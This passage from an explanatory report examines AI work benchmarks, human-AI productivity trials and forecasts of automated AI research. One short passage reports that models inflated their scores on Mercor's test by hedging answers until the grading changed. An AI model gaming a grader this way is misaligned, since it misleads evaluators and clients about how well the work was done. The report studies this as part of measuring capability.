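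*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* distinguishes human-level performance, which means matching people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which also means sharing their errors and doubts. In mathematics, copying human mistakes would only make a system worse at proving things. But for questions about humor or moral acceptability, people's judgments are the standard, and the range of their answers matters as well as the average. A test of whether a machine judges such things as people do therefore requires asking people the same questions.

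A score without a human baseline still needs a point of reference. One option is to have a panel of experts agree on what score would be worrying, preferably before they see the results. The panel's threshold is a judgment, but it stays fixed while models improve. Another option is to compare a new model with a more capable one already in use. This takes little effort and works well for a developer whose model is clearly behind the leaders, but it can miss a gradual rise in danger. If each new model scores 5 points more than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but over ten releases the score rises by 50 points.

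## Which comparisons help forecast the automation of work

A careful human baseline shows whether people or a machine did better on a test. An employer planning next year's hiring also needs to know whether the result predicts what machines will do at work. We have little direct evidence on this, because offices haven't used language models long enough for anyone to compare old scores with later staffing. The grades in this table are therefore judgments, based on how much a forecaster must assume to predict the automation of a job from each measurement.

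| Measurement | Value for forecasting automation | What the forecaster must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware counts, such as synapses | Very low | Computing power turns into skill at a known rate |
| Exam scores | Low, though trends help | A model that knows the subject can also do the work |
| Work samples (tasks taken from or modelled on a job) | Moderate | The rest of the job is no harder, and somebody can specify and check the work |
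| Completed paid projects | Fairly high for similar projects | Clients would trust a machine with the next project |
| Trials of people working with AI | High for the tools and people tested | Newer models and other workplaces would give similar results |

Exams are among the less useful comparisons for forecasting automation because they score isolated answers. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that such scores don't measure whether an AI agent can carry out a task or whether a company can rely on the agent. Three well-known tests are designed to resemble real work more closely, but their results seem to contradict each other.

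### Three tests of professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A model receives a request and any reference files, and produces a document such as a report or spreadsheet. Experts in the occupation compare this with a professional's version, without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83% for GPT-5.4.

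Counting ties makes these figures easy to misread. If a model and a professional each win 40% of comparisons and tie the other 20%, each matches or beats the other 60% of the time. A model can therefore score just above 50% while losing more often than it wins. At 83%, the model lost only 17% of comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless at least 66% of comparisons were ties.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings and games. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11 hours. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on six projects (2.5%). That result is too old to show what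 agents could do by the end of 2026. The human work is also a selected sample, because it excludes projects where the freelancer missed the deadline or the client rejected the result.

A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, built the third test, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026). More than 250 experts submitted past projects that had taken them days or weeks, and the team used these and some commissioned work to create 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. An agent gets a computer with professional software and up to five hours. Programs do most of the grading by comparing the agent's files with a reference version. On many tasks, the agent scores nothing unless it meets a set condition. In a machining plan, for example, the cutting tool must never collide with the part.

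In the original results, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0% of the 152 public tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives newer scores on a revised set of 122 tasks, with Gemini 4 Carbon in the lead at 45.9% (56 tasks) and Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4%. Because the task set changed, the rise from 24.0% to 45.9% doesn't measure progress exactly. Snorkel AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, helped fund the test.

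### Why the headlines disagree

News coverage in July 2026 included PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) and The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026). The first headline fairly summarizes the pass rate. The second claim can't be checked without a human score, and the main results cover only machines. An expert completed each project, so the work is possible, but a second expert might not match the reference closely enough to pass, since one mistake is enough to fail, as on the virology questions.

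The same agent can seem much more or less capable depending on whether its score includes partial credit. Codex with GPT-5.5 fully completed 38.1% of the easiest group of tasks and none of the hardest, but its average across the three groups was about 42% with partial credit. On the revised test, Gemini 4 Carbon averages 77.4% with partial credit. The partial-credit score is the better guide to how much labor an agent saves if a person can repair most of the unfinished work in a few minutes, while the pass rate, the share of tasks fully completed, is better if one wrong figure makes a whole file useless.

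A single model can also score high on one test and low on another. GPT-5.4, which won or tied 83% of comparisons on *GDPval*, fully completed between 7.2% and 20.5% of the Berkeley tasks, depending on the software that ran it. These results are compatible because a report that meets nine of ten requirements can beat a professional's report that meets eight and still fail a test that demands all ten.

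The tasks differ too. Many of *GDPval*'s tasks end in a document, while 34% of the public Berkeley tasks use graphical software as their main tool. Agents often wrote short programs instead of using this software. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of one agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, and attributed about three-quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. An employer could prevent some of these failures by explaining how the company does things, although writing the explanation would take time.

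Test makers also choose how difficult their tasks are. A METR researcher writes that most benchmark developers make tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. Low scores on new tests are therefore normal and don't show that progress has stopped. In November 2026, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported a top score of 12% on a test of fields such as chip design and quantitative trading. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, by contrast, lists a top score of 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting.

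Kan and colleagues chose specific fields because they consider it a mistake to sample tasks from the whole economy. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the best models earn a high return. Their choice makes sense for predicting AI companies' revenue, but predicting unemployment requires sampling tasks from the whole economy, because a field with few workers can bring in a lot of revenue.

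Lenient grading can make models look better than they are. Mercor (2026) found in July that models were raising their scores by hedging, and changed the grading so that hedged answers no longer earned credit. A client who receives three possible valuations of a company still has to work out which is right, so part of the job remains undone.

An employer can avoid some of these problems by testing models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes such a test of six models at the research organization Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that top Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, met the organization's standard for an employee. Another employer's standard might be lower, but the result shows that a model can lead a general ranking and still fall short of what a particular employer requires.

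### Trials of people working with AI

A trial can measure the effect of AI on work directly by letting people use it for some tasks and not for others. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers for 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took about 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Before the trial they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

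That result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, but METR thought the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. If AI helps most with those tasks, leaving them out makes it look less useful.

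METR therefore decided to change the design. The difficulty of finding people willing to work without AI is some evidence that they find it useful, but their opinion can't replace measuring how long the work takes, because the developers in the first trial were wrong about both the direction and the size of the effect.

Figures from everyday work lack a comparison group. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The lab saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But the following month, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

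The 88% is a share of code changes, and it is consistent with almost any saving in working time. Suppose all changes used to take equally long, and the other 12% now take no human time. Total human time falls by 91% if each change that involves a person takes a tenth as long as before, but by only 21% if each takes nine-tenths as long. A forecaster would need to know how long people spend on each change.

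### When handing over a task saves time

One of METR's researchers makes a similar point about time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. To convert a horizon into a productivity gain, researchers would have to measure how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing parts of the work themselves.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a task takes a person T hours. Instructing the AI takes i hours, checking its work takes c hours, and the AI succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person does the whole task again by hand. The expected human time is

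i + c + (1 − p)T

A person who could do a task in 4 hours might instead spend 15 minutes instructing an AI and 45 minutes checking its work. If the AI succeeds half the time and the person does the task when it fails, the person's expected time is 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.5 × 4, or 3 hours. A 50% success rate therefore saves only a quarter of the person's time.

| Success rate | Expected time with a 45-minute check | Expected time with a 2.5-hour check |
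|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 hours | 4.75 hours |
| 90% | 1.4 hours | 3.15 hours |
| 98% | 1.08 hours | 2.83 hours |

If checking takes 2.5 hours, a 50% success rate adds 45 minutes to the original 4 hours. Handing over the task saves time only if the success rate p is greater than (i + c)/T. The AI has to succeed more than 25% of the time with the short check and more than 69% of the time with the long one. Even an AI that never failed would save only 1.25 hours with the long check.

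The success rate matters less when people can tell in advance which tasks the AI will complete. Suppose the AI always succeeds at half of the 4-hour tasks and fails at the rest. A worker who can tell them apart hands over only the first half, which take one hour each, and does the others by hand. The average falls from 3 hours to 2.5. Repairing failed attempts can save even more time. If a repair takes one hour, instead of the four needed to do the task by hand, the average is 1.5 hours at a 50% success rate, even if the worker hands over everything.

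The formula also holds only if the check catches every failure. Suppose it misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure later adds 40 hours of work. With the 45-minute check and a 50% success rate, the expected time rises from 3 hours to 4.8, so using the AI takes longer than working by hand. At a 90% success rate, it rises only from 1.4 hours to 1.76.

### How the AI Futures Project uses this evidence

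The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed the main evidence for its forecasts during 2026. One milestone it forecasts is when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because of data on time horizons.

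By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had become dissatisfied with that method (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). It was unclear which time horizon would correspond to their milestone, or whether any finite horizon would. People also disagreed about whether growth in time horizons would speed up. METR's researcher shows that changing one number in the forecasters' model, the one that controls how quickly successive doublings get easier, can move the predicted arrival of automated coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

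Lifland and colleagues therefore added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. They preferred the second method. If AI makes programmers 1.4 times as fast, the gain is 0.4. They estimated how long this gain takes to double, then extended the trend to the level they expected from automated coding. This method requires fewer assumptions about what a test score means for work, but the gain is harder to measure than a test score.

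In November, another estimate changed the forecast much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR judged Anthropic to be making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They infer that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which is consistent with taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is about 1.74).

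All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a great deal. They use the term to mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected the AI researcher soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

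| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI companies' staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

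The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods overlap. For example, the first method is a simplified version of the last. The last method also gives later dates when the forecasters require a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because that speed-up implies slower growth than their model usually produces.

### Objections to the forecast

The estimate behind the November update is uncertain and covers only one company. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration were between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its contribution would be between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. A month earlier, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, which suggests that other companies may have gained less, though the two companies may have measured progress differently.

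AI's contribution is also hard to separate from that of extra computing power, to which Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration. In Tadepalli's model of software progress, described earlier, AI would have to make research labor about 2.6 times as productive to speed up progress 1.7-fold through labor alone. Claims of a 1.7-fold gain in overall progress need strong evidence because, as Lifland and colleagues also stress, such a gain is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

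Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7-fold in November 2026. Suppose that 4% was right, and that an estimate like METR's would show such a speed-up 80% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it didn't. The chance that the speed-up was real would then be 0.032/(0.032 + 0.096), or 25%. A forecaster who trusted the old model should therefore have moved only part of the way toward METR's estimate. The best reply to this argument is that the model deserved little trust, but Lifland and colleagues had not worked out why it was wrong. They also published quickly and acknowledged that their modeling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

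The forecasters' predictions have not been consistently too fast or too slow. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. But their November estimate of AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. Another forecast made from time horizons was too slow. *METR Time Horizons* gave early 2028 as the time when AI might double the speed of AI companies' internal research. If METR is right about Anthropic, the company was close to that more than a year earlier.

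Staff reports are also a doubtful input. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may be too optimistic, and developers' estimates in METR's first trial show how large the error can be. But this method gave the latest date of the five methods, so correcting for optimism would widen the disagreement among them.

### From a capable model to a changed job

Even an accurate forecast of capability would not be enough to predict when companies will automate the work. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap between AI's benchmark results and its economic effects largely to a lack of tests based on real work. Better tests would help developers find and fix weaknesses. But a company also has to decide whether a model is reliable enough for a particular use, estimate the cost of supervision, and settle who will pay for mistakes.

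The reliability a company needs depends on the task. In a discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, one commenter argued that the success rate has to be higher when users can't easily check the result or when failure is expensive. Programmers can often run tests and restore an earlier version, but a ship's crew can't undo a collision with a dock. An AI can also become more reliable without needing much less supervision. A METR researcher notes that an AI that needs half as many human interventions may fail in more complex ways, so each intervention takes longer.

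Running the models is often cheap. Using Codex with GPT-5.5 on the 67 tasks in the easiest Berkeley group cost $243, or about $9.50 for each task it fully completed. A single 45-minute check by a person paid $40 an hour costs $30. Making the results easier to check could therefore lower the total cost of such a task much more than cheaper models would.

Liability for errors can outweigh the savings from automation. Suppose one engineering drawing in 1,000 contains an undetected error that causes $500,000 of damage. The expected loss is $500 per drawing. If AI made such errors slightly more common, the added losses could exceed what the firm saved on producing the drawings. Professional rules can also require a licensed person to take responsibility for the work, which gives that person a strong reason to check it thoroughly even when the model is usually right.

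Finally, the tests leave out much of the labor market. Sun and colleagues chose their fields by screening American occupations for valuable work that people can do at a computer and whose results can be checked. They kept 117 of the 867 occupations in the official classification, or 13%, and added a few newer fields. The excluded occupations may contain some work AI could do, but a perfect score on the test would not show that AI could replace a nurse or an electrician.

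Even the jobs on the list include duties that the test doesn't cover, such as finding out what a client really wants. Suppose a firm has ten consultants who each spend a fifth of the week with clients, and AI takes over the rest of their work. The firm could serve the same clients with two consultants. Or it could lower its prices, keep all ten and serve five times as many clients. Which happens depends on how many more people would hire consultants at the lower price.
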